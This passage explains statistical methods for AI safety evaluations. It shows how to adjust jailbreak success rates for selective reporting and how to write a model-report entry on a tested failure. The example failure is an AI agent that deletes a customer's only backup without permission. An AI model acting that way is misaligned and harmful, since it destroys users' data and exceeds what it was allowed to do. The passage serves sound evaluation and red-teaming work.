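Suppose a paper reports that a jailbreak worked on 45 of 100 requests, but not how many other attacks the team tried. That number can't be calculated from the 45%, so an analyst can calculate the expected re-test rate under several assumptions about it and report the range.

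| Assumption | Expected re-test rate |
|---|---|
| The team tried only this attack | 45% |
| Best of 10 equally good attacks | 38% |
| Best of 50 equally good attacks | 34% |
| Best of 500 equally good attacks | 31% |
| Best of any number of very different attacks (average 20%, M of 1) | 45% |

The middle rows use Messing's formula for the winner's curse. The last row uses shrinkage, for which the number of attacks doesn't matter once the population is known. A reader could conclude that the rate on new requests is probably between 31% and 45%, and that the lower end requires hundreds of attacks of nearly equal strength. This range leaves out the chance error from testing only 100 requests, which has a standard error of about 5 points, so it isn't a confidence interval.

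The analyst should also drop any assumptions that can't explain the published result. For example, if the average success rate were 10% and M were 100, even the best of 500 attacks would almost never reach 45%, so the analyst should not use the 27.5% estimate that shrinkage gives under those assumptions.

An analyst with a larger collection of published results can use a more formal method. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) models which results get reported and corrects the whole collection for that selection. The method still needs strong assumptions about how the selection works, and an analyst of jailbreak papers would have little evidence for them.

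Ranges are also useful when nobody knows how people will use a model. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) averages a model's reliability across types of task, weighted by how common each type is. When usage is uncertain, each weight can be a probability distribution instead of a fixed number.

### A model report entry

Suppose the testers in the 40-scenario example get access to the model again, and the worst scenario fails in 92 of 400 fresh runs, or 23%. This is close to the expected 25%, but the match is partly luck, because the estimate's range for the true rate was about 14% to 38%. The fresh result should now replace the estimate. Adding the prior and the screening runs would barely change it, giving (1.84 + 10 + 92) / (23 + 25 + 400), or 23.2%.

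Only the failure rate needs correcting. If an agent deletes a customer's only backup, the loss is equally serious whether it happens in 40% of runs or 23%. A report should describe the failure and its severity first, without adjusted numbers. Somebody should read the record of the run before publication, because a false alarm by the judge would undermine the finding.

For this example, the entry might read:

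The agent can delete a customer's only backup without permission. Two testers confirmed one such deletion from the full record of the run and rated the harm as severe because nobody could restore the data. In screening, the agent failed in 10 of 25 runs of this scenario (40%). The testers selected it because it had the highest failure rate of 40 scenarios, each with 25 runs, so 40% is probably too high. From the results for all 40 (m = 8%, M = 23), they expected a re-test rate of about 25%. They then made 400 fresh runs under the same conditions, and the agent failed in 23% of them (95% confidence interval roughly 19% to 27%), which is the best estimate of the failure rate in this scenario. The severity rating is unchanged.
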